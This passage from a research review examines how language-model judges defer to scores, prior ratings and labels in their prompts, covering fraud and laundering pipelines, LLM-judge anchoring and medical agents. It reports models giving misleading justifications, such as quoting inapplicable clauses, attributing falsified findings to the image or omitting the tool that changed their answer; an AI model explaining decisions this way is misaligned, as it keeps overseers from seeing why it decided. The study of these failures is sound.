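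Without a score, Llama 8B flagged most Bitcoin transactions and Qwen 14B flagged fewer than a third. Under the pipeline prompt, Llama 8B's answers differed from those runs mainly when it was given the low score, and Qwen 14B's mainly when it was given the high score.

Anonymous features may not be the whole explanation. Chaughule and colleagues also ran the pipeline on AMLworld, a synthetic dataset of bank transfers with readable amounts, currencies and payment formats. On its own, the judge flagged 13 of the 40 legitimate transfers that the detector had scored above 0.5 and none of the 40 that it had scored below 0.5. The judge caught one of 20 laundering transfers, all of which the detector had scored below 0.5. This is weaker evidence than a score injection, because high-scoring and low-scoring transfers also differ in their features.

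All four judges date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for the frontier models of 2026. The improvement from Llama 8B to Llama 70B on readable cases suggests that more capable models would better resist a wrong score when the facts are clear, but it doesn't suggest they would do so when they cannot interpret the record.

### Intermediate scores and the presence of a score

To fill in the range between 0.10 and 0.90, Chaughule and colleagues ran the judge on 120 Bitcoin transactions at five score levels and once with the score hidden, keeping the evidence fixed. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were flags.

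| Score shown | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 62 |
| Hidden | 100 | 58 |

Llama's verdict is close to a step function of the score. It flagged no transactions at scores up to 0.3 and all of them at 0.7 and above. A model that weighed the score against the evidence would start flagging different transactions at different scores, so its flag rate would climb gradually, as Qwen's did. The step is consistent with the instruction to match a risk tier, and the pipeline's rules treat scores of 0.70 and above as high.

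Both models flagged transactions at almost the same rate with a score of 0.9 as with the score hidden, so the score's effect came almost entirely from low scores preventing flags. This mostly helped in this sample because 112 of the 120 transactions were licit, so a judge that cleared everything at 0.1 was right far more often than one that saw no score and flagged everything.

A model might also react to the presence of a risk assessment in its prompt, whatever the score. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* with an ablation, an experiment that removes or scrambles one part of a system to see what it contributes. Their small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, read messages from a possible scammer and chose to reject them, ask for clarification or comply.

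In some conditions, the prompt also included a risk block, a short structured summary with a risk score and other fields, such as the type of request and how often the same sender or organisation recurred. The score came from a graph network, a model trained on the links between senders, organisations and contact details. The network had two versions, a temporal one that took the order of events into account and a static one that did not.

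The most informative part of the ablation used harmless conversations. The network had correctly given them low scores, averaging about 0.07 in the temporal version and 0.35 in the static one. Jiang and colleagues replaced those scores with high ones taken from scams and left the other fields unchanged. The table gives the false alarm rate, which is the percentage of these harmless conversations rejected, averaged over two runs of 160 conversations each.

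| Setting | No risk block | Block with its true low score | Block with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, static | 46 | 69 | 90 |
| Single message, temporal | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| Several rounds, static | 36 | 96 | 98 |
| Several rounds, temporal | 36 | 88 | 98 |

A score of 0.07 is evidence that a conversation is harmless, so it should have made rejections less common. But in the multi-round temporal setting, adding a block with that score raised the rejection rate from 36% to 88%. Replacing the low score with a high one added another 10 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute roughly three quarters of the total increase to the presence of the block, but in their figures the share ranges from about half in the single-message static setting to nearly all in the multi-round static one.

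They conclude that the model treated high scores as a warning but low scores as only weak reassurance. That is plausible, but the design can't fully establish it. The block contained several fields besides the score, and no condition removed the score alone, so the other fields may have caused much of the increase. The prompt also told the model to prefer rejection when the block indicated a scam. A rejection rate of 88% or 96% leaves little room for a high score to raise it.

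The researchers shuffled the scores among real scams so that each conversation had a different scam's score. The model rejected the scams about as early as before. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean earlier rejection, no result changed by more than 0.03, and some rose while others fell. This is weak evidence that the model ignored the score, because nearly all the scams had scores between 0.68 and 0.85, and swapping one high score for another shouldn't change much even if the model uses it.

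Low scores had different effects in the two experiments. A score of 0.1 eliminated Llama 8B's flags, whereas a score of 0.07 did little to restrain the small Qwen model. The prompts may explain the difference. The money-laundering prompt assigned a verdict to every score tier, so a low score meant the model should clear the transaction. The scam prompt mentioned the risk block only as a possible reason to reject. Jiang and colleagues ran this ablation on only one model, so differences between the models could also explain the results.

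### How far the score carries through the pipeline

A judge that copies a score does harm only if its verdict affects the outcome. In the full money-laundering pipeline, one model scores the transaction and another scores the wallets linked to it. An investigator agent gathers evidence, a compliance agent retrieves regulatory clauses, and the judge then gives its verdict. A gate, another language-model check, cancels the judge's flag if the cited clauses don't support it. Finally, a fixed rule called the override flags any transaction linked to a wallet that scores at least 0.90, whatever the judge concluded.

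Chaughule and colleagues wanted to know which component was responsible for the flags. They saved the evidence for the 120 transactions and reran the later steps with every combination of the judge, gate and override switched on or off. When switched off, the judge abstains, the gate lets every flag through, and the override never fires.

They then divided the credit among the components using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages how much each component changes the probability of a flag when it joins the pipeline, across every order in which the components could join.

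Suppose the judge flags a transaction, the gate cancels the flag, and no linked wallet has a high score. If the judge joins before the gate, it adds a flag and the gate removes it. If the gate joins first, neither changes anything. Averaged over the two orders, the judge's credit is +0.5 and the gate's is −0.5. Deleting the judge and comparing the outcomes would have suggested that it did nothing.

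These are the credits with Llama 8B as the judge and the real scores in place.

| Transactions | Override | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 licit controls | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 linked to wallets labelled illicit | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The pipeline's average probability of flagging a transaction was 0.587, and the override accounted for 0.554 of that, or about 94%. The judge's contribution came entirely from licit controls, where every flag is a false alarm, and the gate cancelled most of the judge's flags there. Of the 40 transactions linked to illicit wallets, the judge flagged none and the override flagged 31, only four of which were themselves illicit.

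The override also explains why the judge's deference hardly affected the final result. In the sweep, Llama went from flagging nothing to flagging everything, but the share of transactions with a final flag rose by only 3.7 percentage points. With Qwen as the judge, that share did not change. The gate let through 32 of Llama's 600 flags and none of Qwen's, and the override determined the rest.

The gate's prompt contained nothing about the transaction's behaviour, so the gate was not correcting the judge's reading of the evidence. Chaughule and colleagues conclude that the gate responded to which clauses the compliance agent had retrieved. If a developer improved the retrieval, or removed the gate because it seemed too strict, the judge's deference might start to affect the outcome.

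The score had more influence on suspicious activity reports, the formal reports that financial firms send to the authorities. A fixed rule in the pipeline blocks a report unless the transaction score is at least 0.70. To separate the rule's effect from the judge's, the researchers gave them different scores. Raising only the rule's score from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the escalation rate by 32 percentage points with Llama as the judge and 55 with Qwen. Raising only the judge's score had no effect, because the rule's score stayed low and the rule blocked every report.

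These results don't show that the override was a good substitute for judgement. On a separate set of 74 difficult transactions from outside the wallet model's training period, the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions (46%) and 18 of 48 licit ones (38%), and all of those flags came from the override. Hiding the score from the judge barely changed the result.

A technical fault nearly hid the judge's behaviour. In the first runs, the developers had not set the length of text the model could read, so the server cut off long prompts without warning. When Chaughule and colleagues reproduced the fault with a limit of about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the judge gave no verdict in 70% of cases. The missing text made the judge look like a cautious component that seldom flagged anything.

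The researchers found a similar division of labour in two published systems. In OCR-APT, which detects cyberattacks, a graph network selects suspicious groups of events and a language model writes an attack report on each. The researchers gave the language model all 26 candidate groups, including benign ones that the network hadn't flagged. It described all 26 as attacks, although 18 were benign. It still did so after they removed the alarm wording from the prompt and asked whether each group was malicious or benign. The network's selection therefore determined which groups counted as attacks, and the language model only described them.

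In RiskTagger, the cryptocurrency system whose grades varied widely from run to run, the grades hardly affected the final label. The code turned every grade of suspicion into the same positive label and dropped addresses the model considered unsuspicious. Planting high-risk tags changed the label of at most one address in each group of 20. Chaughule and colleagues ran both systems with a local 8-billion-parameter Llama model instead of the original models, so the results are better evidence of how the pipelines are built than of how well they normally perform.

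### Written reasons and the score

An analyst who reviews a flagged transaction usually sees a written justification. In the money-laundering pipeline, the judge's justifications cite regulations, and Chaughule and colleagues tested whether the cited clauses mattered. They kept the facts of each typology case unchanged, hid the score, and replaced the relevant clauses with clauses about a different kind of laundering.

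Llama 8B still flagged 90% of the violating cases, compared with 100% under the right clauses, and Llama 70B flagged at least 97%. Only Qwen 14B under the neutral prompt responded strongly to the change, and its flag rate fell from 99% to 41%. The facts still described a violation, so the flags could still be correct, but the judges often gave the wrong legal basis for them. Llama 8B quoted an inapplicable clause word for word as its basis in 50 of 123 flags, Llama 70B in 103 of 138, and Qwen 14B in 87 of 98.

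All those quotations passed the pipeline's citation check, which only tests whether the quoted words appear in the retrieved documents. The check helps catch invented quotations, and in the pipeline's earlier runs it removed at least one citation from 37 of 160 assessments. It doesn't test whether a genuine clause applies to the case. An analyst could therefore receive a flag with a verified quotation from a real regulation, even though the wallet rule caused the flag and the clause concerns something else.

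A model can also wrongly cite a score as the reason for a decision that something else changed. In a loan example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model approved an application with a credit score of 584 when it was written in flawless English, but rejected a version with the same financial details and frequent grammatical errors. The model explained the rejection by calling the credit score "simply too low to approve". Both versions had the same score, so it can't explain why the decision changed.

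Medical systems face a similar risk when a language model relies on measurements from other software. *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (2026) uses the term evidence hijacking for tool output that is relevant but wrong. Its example is an incorrect cup-to-disc ratio, an optic nerve measurement used to screen for glaucoma. A filter that removes irrelevant information would keep this number because the model needs it. An estimate of the tool's overall reliability doesn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't show which reading is wrong.

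There is some experimental evidence that wrong information of this kind changes how models read images, but it comes from statements, not numerical scores. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested models with questions about 100 medical images of typical anatomy and 100 of atypical anatomy. One version of the prompt said that the image probably showed atypical anatomy and named the answer that would follow. This reversed the accuracy gap between typical and atypical images. The hint was right for the atypical images and wrong for the typical ones, so the reversal combines gains on the former with losses on the latter and does not give a rate of induced errors.

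*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) examines the explanations that accompany such errors. In this pilot audit, models first assessed an image themselves and then received a false finding attributed to a source such as a software tool or a radiologist. The researchers divided the cases in which a model adopted the false finding into 11 groups by model and condition. In ten groups, no explanation mentioned a disagreement with the finding, and in the other, two of 13 explanations did.

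In 67% to 100% of the explanations, depending on the group, the models instead cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer. One model had correctly described the diaphragm as having a normal dome shape, but after seeing the false finding, it reported "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" in the same image. When the false finding came from a tool, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, did not mention the tool in 40% of its explanations. A reader of those explanations could not tell that the model had changed its answer or why. Another language model classified the explanations, so the exact percentages depend on its accuracy.

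Explanations can also be unreliable when a model only has to justify a score. In *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor*, Ormerod and Kwako (2024) trained four small models to grade students' work, then put each model's grade into a new prompt and asked why the work had earned it. They examined 92 explanations, all for grades that matched a human rater's.

One student wrote that painting a doghouse black would make it warmer. The answer earned one of two points because it didn't cite experimental results. Phi-3, a Microsoft model, explained this correctly. Llama 3 overlooked the omission, claimed that the student had been unclear about the effect of the colour, and treated the choice of black as a requirement. The score was right, so a wrong score can't have caused the bad explanation. Studies that ask models to explain wrong scores therefore need a comparison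 with correct scores, because models would invent some of the reasons even if the score were right.

In one credit-scoring case, the reasons a model invented all supported the score. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* examines an explanation that a 2.7-billion-parameter model wrote for a loan applicant. The prompt gave a 94% probability of default, a "high" risk label and the main factors behind the prediction, including whether each raised or lowered the risk. The applicant wanted to borrow $92,000, equal to a year's income.

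The explanation gave the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and plan to fund a business venture as reasons for the risk. According to the credit model's attributions, age, income and the venture had lowered the predicted risk. The explanation didn't mention the size of the loan, which had raised the predicted risk far more than any other factor.

According to the paper, the language model's general beliefs about lending, including that a high income is good, overrode the supplied factors. That belief does not explain the error about income, because it agrees with the attribution. The "high" label is a simpler explanation, since a model given the conclusion may present whatever it mentions as support for it. However, this is a single case, and nobody changed the score to see whether the reasons changed too.

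*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that models under a tightly constrained prompt could reliably repeat a supplied ranking of the factors behind a credit decision. Without the ranking, the factors they chose only partly matched the credit model's. The paper suggests giving a model both the applicant's details and a supplied ranking, to test whether it follows the ranking or overrides it with its own reasoning. Adding a high or low score to the same prompt would show whether the score changes which factors the model presents as harmful.

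## Experiments with earlier ratings and uninformative numbers

A random number used as an anchor in the prompt carries no information, so any systematic movement towards it is an error, and the experimenter doesn't need to work out how reliable its source might be.

A model clearly errs if its judgement shifts toward a visibly irrelevant number, like the one from the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Some experiments instead present a random number as a genuine rating. The model has no evidence that the rating is fake, and a real one might have deserved some weight. These experiments can still show whether a second verdict is independent of the first, and people usually ask for a second verdict because they want an independent one.

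### Earlier scores shown to LLM judges

Kapetanovic and colleagues used disguised random ratings in their August 2026 study of LLM judges. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of "competent but not exceptional" quality, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The judges rated each text from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

- **No metadata.** The prompt contained the task, the text and the scoring rubric.
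- **Revision note.** The prompt also said that the text was a revision.
- **Full metadata.** The prompt also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, drawn at random between 0 and 3.99 and so always below the 4.0 needed for acceptance.

Each text stayed the same in all three conditions, so an independent judge's average rating of it should have stayed the same too. Eight models rated every text 100 times per condition at each of four temperature settings. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares full metadata with no metadata.

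| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
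| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, although the changes for Gemma and Llama 70B were tiny. The acceptance changes for the 70B and 8B Llama models were indistinguishable from zero. Claude's wide interval means its reaction varied a lot from text to text.

A large drop in score doesn't always mean a large drop in acceptance, which depends on how many ratings were just above 4.0 to begin with. DeepSeek-R1's mean score fell nearly four times as far as Gemma's, but its acceptance rate fell slightly less. In a workflow that sends rejected texts back for revision, a judge like Claude 4.5 Sonnet could put an adequate draft through several extra rounds.

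Llama 3.1 8B was the only judge to show no clear effect, yet it almost always followed the fraud score in Chaughule and colleagues' pipeline. The prompt in that pipeline told the model to match its verdict to the score's risk tier, whereas in this experiment the score was a passing detail in a block of metadata. How much a model defers to a score under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how much it will defer under another.

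Some of the texts already had ratings close to 5, so their ratings had little room to rise. To check whether this explained the result, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text where the average rating without metadata was at least 3.0 and below 4.5. Ratings fell in 50 of the 60, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.227 points, so the scale's upper limit can't fully explain the result.

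A harder problem is that every prior score was a failing one, so lower ratings could come either from a judge moving towards the number or from a judge being harsher on resubmitted work. Random prior scores from the whole scale would have separated the two explanations, because only a judge that followed the number would have rated texts higher after a prior score of 4.9 than after one of 1.0.

The effect also depended on the kind of text. It averaged −0.047 points for code review and between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other three categories. The study used five texts per category, which is too few to explain the difference.

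### The score's presence and its value

A judge that averaged the prior score with its own rating would lower its rating more after a 1.0 than after a 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 using its token probabilities. Before a language model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every candidate, and GPT-4.1's interface shows the probabilities of the most likely ones. The researchers could therefore see how likely the model was to write a 4 or a 5 as the first digit of its rating.

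The experiment used one creative-writing text on which the effect was large, with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 and 100 calls for each. Without metadata, the first digit was a 5 with probability 0.926 and a 4 with probability 0.074. With full metadata, the probability of a 4 was almost exactly 1 for all four prior scores. Full metadata lowered the mean rating from 5.00 to 4.36. The revision note alone lowered it to 4.80, so nearly a third of the drop occurred without any number in the prompt.

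This resembles the scam experiment, where adding a risk block raised the rejection rate even when the score in it was low. But the evidence that the prior score's value doesn't matter is weak, because the rating's first digit would be 4 whether the prior score moved the rating to 4.2 or 4.6. On another text, a summary, GPT-4.1's rating did depend on the value, rising by about 0.27 points for each extra point of prior score. That is a difference of nearly 0.8 between prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9.

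In the same probe on three Llama models, the smallest showed a weak version of GPT-4.1's pattern, with a drop of 0.12 points, and the two larger ones barely responded to the metadata.

Even the overall drop can't be attributed to the prior score, because the full metadata also included the attempt number and had a different layout. "Attempt: 4" alone suggests that the text has already failed three times, which might make a judge harsher. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that separating these causes would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score. Without that test, the table above shows only the effect of the whole metadata block.

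### Wrong labels on real messages

The 20 texts had no correct rating, so they couldn't show whether the metadata made judges less accurate. To test this, the researchers used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier built on Llama 3 8B got 219 of them right and 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 judged the messages again, with and without an earlier label in the metadata.

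For the 222 misclassified messages, the label shown was the wrong label the classifier had actually given. Showing it lowered the correction rate from 21.62% to 11.26%, as described earlier. With the revision note alone, the rate was 22.97%, so the note didn't cause the drop. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as the classifier on 65.77% of these messages without seeing the classifier's label, and on 81.53% when the metadata included it.

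For the other 219 messages, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. This produced the 17 induced errors mentioned earlier, 10.18% of the messages that GPT-4.1 had judged correctly without a label. Regression to the mean may have inflated that rate, but it can't explain why accuracy over all 219 messages fell from 76.26% to 68.49%.

A wrong label differs from a random score, which is uninformative. GPT-4.1 could not tell that these labels were wrong, and in the real system the earlier label would have been right about half the time. Whether the label deserved any weight depends on how accurate GPT-4.1 was without it, which can be calculated from the study's percentages.

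| Messages | GPT-4.1 right without a label | GPT-4.1 wrong without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right (219) | 167 | 52 |
| Classifier wrong (222) | 48 | 174 |

GPT-4.1 judged 215 of the 441 messages correctly, slightly fewer than the classifier it was supposed to check. The classifier alone was right on 52 messages, and GPT-4.1 alone was right on 48. A judge that always repeated the classifier's label would therefore have been about as accurate as one that never saw the label.

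The experiment never showed GPT-4.1 a correct earlier label, so it measured only the harm that labels can do. GPT-4.1 made 23 fewer corrections when it saw the wrong labels. If correct labels had fixed at least 23 of its 52 errors in the top row and caused no new ones, showing the classifier's labels would not have lowered overall accuracy. But a company that pays for a second judge mainly wants it to find the first one's mistakes, and GPT-4.1 found only about half as many when it could see the label.

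### Anchoring tests from 2023 to 2025

Researchers had been testing language models for anchoring for several years before anyone tested LLM judges for it, and the early results conflicted. Jones and Steinhardt reported anchoring in 2022, but Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge could not replicate it in GPT-3 (*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, 2023).

Shaki and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the length of random strings of 40 to 60 symbols. They chose a quantity the model could only estimate, because an anchor should not shift an answer it can give exactly. The prompt was a fragment of computer code that first set an unrelated variable to a small number (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90). The average estimate was 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones. In another version, the anchor was the stated length of a different string, and estimates moved away from it, averaging 45.8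 after a short string and 42.0 after a long one.

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found strong anchoring effects in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They used 62 questions from an online prediction game. One asked for Tesla's share price the following Tuesday. Every version of the prompt gave the price from the previous Tuesday, $334.34. One version added that day's low of $326.00, and another added its high of $343.55. GPT-4's average estimate was $4.20 higher when the prompt included the day's high than when it included the low.

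The usual measure in these studies is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. GPT-4 averaged about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who had answered the same questions.

On 12 questions, the added number was a prediction attributed to someone from the game, such as "Tom". The models nearly copied these predictions. In one case, the two predictions were 16 apart and GPT-4o's average answers were 15.3 apart. But following the added numbers may be reasonable, because a prediction from someone who plays the game is advice, and a day's high and low are facts about a share price. Much of what Lou and Sun measured is therefore deference to informative numbers, which is not necessarily error.

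*CBEval* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a wrong number helped. The models tested said that "barrier" contains two r's. When the prompt added that a friend insisted on four, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered three, which is correct. The models may have moved partway towards the friend's answer, or the disagreement may have led them to recount.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested numbers related to the question separately from unrelated ones. For 60 questions, the prompt first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked for an estimate. For another 40, the prompt began with an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. The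 table shows the percentage of questions on which a model's answers changed by more than a set amount, for five of the 11 models.

| Model | Higher-or-lower question | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 50 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 15 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning mode | 33 | 5 |

The slot machine had little effect on most stronger models' answers, but the figure in the higher-or-lower question still influenced them. That influence is also easier to justify, since someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords seems to be hinting that 2,500 is plausible. The right-hand column may overstate anchoring. Huang and colleagues measured how far the answer changed in either direction, so the measure would also include changes caused by an odd sentence that didn't pull the answer toward the number.

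### Why the results differ, and how newer models fare

Whether the model already has an answer explains much of the disagreement. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, which no model could know, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01. The index for people is about 0.49, and their answers shift substantially even when they know something about the subject.

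An index near 1 on an invented quantity isn't necessarily evidence of bias, because the model had no other information, as with the unreadable Bitcoin records. The paper acknowledges that distinguishing bias from sensible use of a hint would require questions on which the model has partial knowledge.

A model's confidence appears to affect its resistance to anchors more than its accuracy does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which Owusu and Feldman found that models could resist anchors when they were confident but wrong, and were still susceptible when they were accurate but unsure. A confident model can therefore keep a wrong answer even when the supplied number would have corrected it.

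The apparent relevance of the number matters too. GPT-3's answers did not move towards a number in an unrelated line of code, while GPT-4o nearly copied a prediction from someone in the game. But those experiments used different questions and models. To isolate relevance, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) describes a test that gives the same model the same number twice, once as the output of a random-number generator and once as a figure from a "reliable reference source". The models include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

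The anchors in this test are the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. If the true value is 90, they are 135 and 60. Jhang calculates the index from logarithms, so it compares ratios rather than differences. A model that answers 108 with the high anchor and 72 with the low one has an index of ln(108/72) / ln(135/60), which is 0.5. That index would be an error if the anchors came from the random generator. It might be sensible if they came from the reference source, although a model that knows the true value can reasonably ignore both sources. Subtracting the random-generator index from the reference-source index shows how well the model distinguishes a useful source from noise.

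The evidence on whether stronger models are anchored less is mixed. In Huang and colleagues' test, larger models and reasoning models were anchored less often. Lou and Sun found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed the hints more consistently than GPT-3.5, which accounted for nine of the 11 answers that moved the wrong way. These findings are compatible, because GPT-3.5's answers varied so much between runs that the variation could hide an anchoring effect.

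Among models released in 2026, newer ones are not reliably more resistant to the influence of a supplied count. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested how models count errors when the prompt supplies a count. Its sensitivity index compares the results with those from a prompt without a number. The table shows the index when the supplied count was too low.

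| Model | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.12 |

GPT-5.4 was much more sensitive than GPT-4o, which is about two years older. The Gemini models were the least sensitive, but they undercounted the errors whatever number the prompt gave, and even the true count made no significant difference to their answers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the supplied count whether it was true or false. On this task, the most resistant models also benefited least from good information. A sensitivity of zero isn't ideal here, because someone who says how many errors there are may well know.

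These results don't support a general claim that frontier models are no longer susceptible to anchoring. A strong model has learned more facts, so it is uncertain about fewer trivia questions, and it is better at recognizing that a number from a slot machine is irrelevant to a question about pelicans. Neither advantage helps much when the task is to rate an essay and the prompt presents the number as an earlier judge's rating.

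### Scored examples that steady a judge's scale

Some developers deliberately put a score in a judge's prompt. A judge that rates texts one at a time has to set its own standard for a 7 out of 10, and that standard may change from one call to the next. A scored example could give it a fixed point of comparison.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this with GPT-5.4 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. Each of its 1,753 examples has a question and four responses, one of them the best. The judge rates each response separately on a scale of 1 to 10 and passes only if the best response gets the highest score outright. Before each rating, the researchers showed the judge another question with a response and the score GPT-5.4 had given it. The first row of results below uses one rating per response, and the second uses the average of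 eight.

| Ratings per response | No example | Good response as example | Poor response as example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 71.7% | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| Eight, averaged | 81.5% | within 0.2 points of 81.5% | 81.7% |

With a single rating, the example raised accuracy by one or two points, within each figure's margin of error of about two points. An example from a different category of question worked as well as a good response from the same category (72.4%), so any benefit probably came from more consistent use of the scale, not from information about the subject. Averaging eight ratings raised accuracy by nearly ten points, and the example then added essentially nothing. Lail and Markham suggest that averaging had already removed the noise that the example would have reduced.

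Unlike a bare "Prior score: 2.1", a reference score comes with the text that earned it, so the judge can compare that text with the one it is rating and work out what the number means.

The example could still anchor the ratings, and this benchmark would be unlikely to detect it, because all four responses to a question were rated after the same example. If a low-scoring example lowered every rating by half a point, the best response would still win. But a judge that accepts texts rated 4.0 or higher would reject more of them after the same shift. Developers who add a scored example to that kind of judge should therefore check the acceptance rate as well as the ranking.

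## Experiments that vary who gives the prediction and which way it points

A prompt that contains a score often names its source, such as a human analyst or a machine-learning system. The score may support or contradict the conclusion the model would reach without it, and it may indicate that a case is safe or dangerous. A model that weighed scores only by their reliability would consider the source only as evidence of accuracy, and would give equally strong evidence the same weight whichever way it pointed.

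### Human and machine labels

Feng and colleagues tested the effect of labels by having GPT-4 merge two predictions into one. In each round, the prompt gave the two current predictions, along with the correct value and each predictor's accuracy from the previous round. The prompt described each predictor as human or as a machine-learning algorithm, or left its identity unknown. The researchers calculated the weight of each prediction in the final answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

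An unlabelled predictor that had been exactly right in the previous round received a weight of about 61. The human label lowered a predictor's weight by 1.5 points, and the machine label lowered it by 0.2, which was not statistically significant. If a human predicts 40 and an algorithm predicts 60, shifting 1.5 points of weight from the human to the algorithm moves the final answer by only 0.3.

The design probably dilutes the effect, though. The two weights in a pair always add up to 100, so two predictors labelled human average 50 each, however strongly the model discounts humans. Only pairs with different labels can show a preference, but the regression pools them with same-label pairs.

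Each extra unit of error in the previous round also lowered a predictor's weight by 0.29 points, so the human label lowered it about as much as five units of error did. When both predictors were more accurate, the label had about the same effect as one unit of error.

Feng and colleagues' regression doesn't support their further claim that the model penalised human errors more severely than algorithmic ones. Each unit of error took an extra 0.063 points from a human-labelled predictor and an extra 0.075 from a machine-labelled one, compared with an unlabelled predictor.

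The evidence on position is also weak. When one predictor was clearly less accurate, the discount on humans was 1.6 points if the less accurate predictor came first and 2.5 points if it came second. The difference between these estimates is about as large as their standard errors.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 how much it trusted each predictor. When both predictors made large errors, its trust ratings did not differ significantly by label, even though the weight it gave their predictions did. Asking a model whether it trusts a source may therefore not reveal how it will use that source.

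In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models in mid-2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music. The prompt did not say how well either one performed. Every model gave the human expert a higher average rating, by margins from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for Llama 3 70B.

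For six of the tasks, the researchers then had the same models bet $100 on whether a human expert or an algorithm would get the next case right. The prompt listed ten past predictions by each, along with the actual outcomes. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half the trials, so a model that bet according to accuracy would have chosen the human and the algorithm equally often.

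The models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time when predicting students' performance and 69.6% of the time when predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm in 52.8% of trials and the human in 34.6%, and expressed no preference in the rest.

A rate of 70% means the models made many clearly bad bets. Even if they backed the algorithm every time it was better, they must have backed it in about 40% of the trials where the human was better. When a probation officer has made nine correct predictions out of ten and an algorithm has made five, those records should outweigh any expectation that the algorithm will predict reoffending better, though that expectation may be sensible at the outset. When Bo and colleagues called both predictors algorithms and gave them arbitrary names, the models as a group showed no consistent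 preference, so the human and machine labels probably caused the bias.

The bias was considerably weaker when the researchers repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The table gives the probability that a model would bet on the better predictor in a typical task, calculated from the coefficients of the study's two regressions.

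| Models | Human was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | Over 99% |

The remaining preference for algorithms fell just short of statistical significance. The average gap between trust ratings for humans and for algorithms nearly disappeared, and the newer models rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would explain. The 70% figure therefore describes models from 2024 and isn't a reliable guide to how current ones behave.

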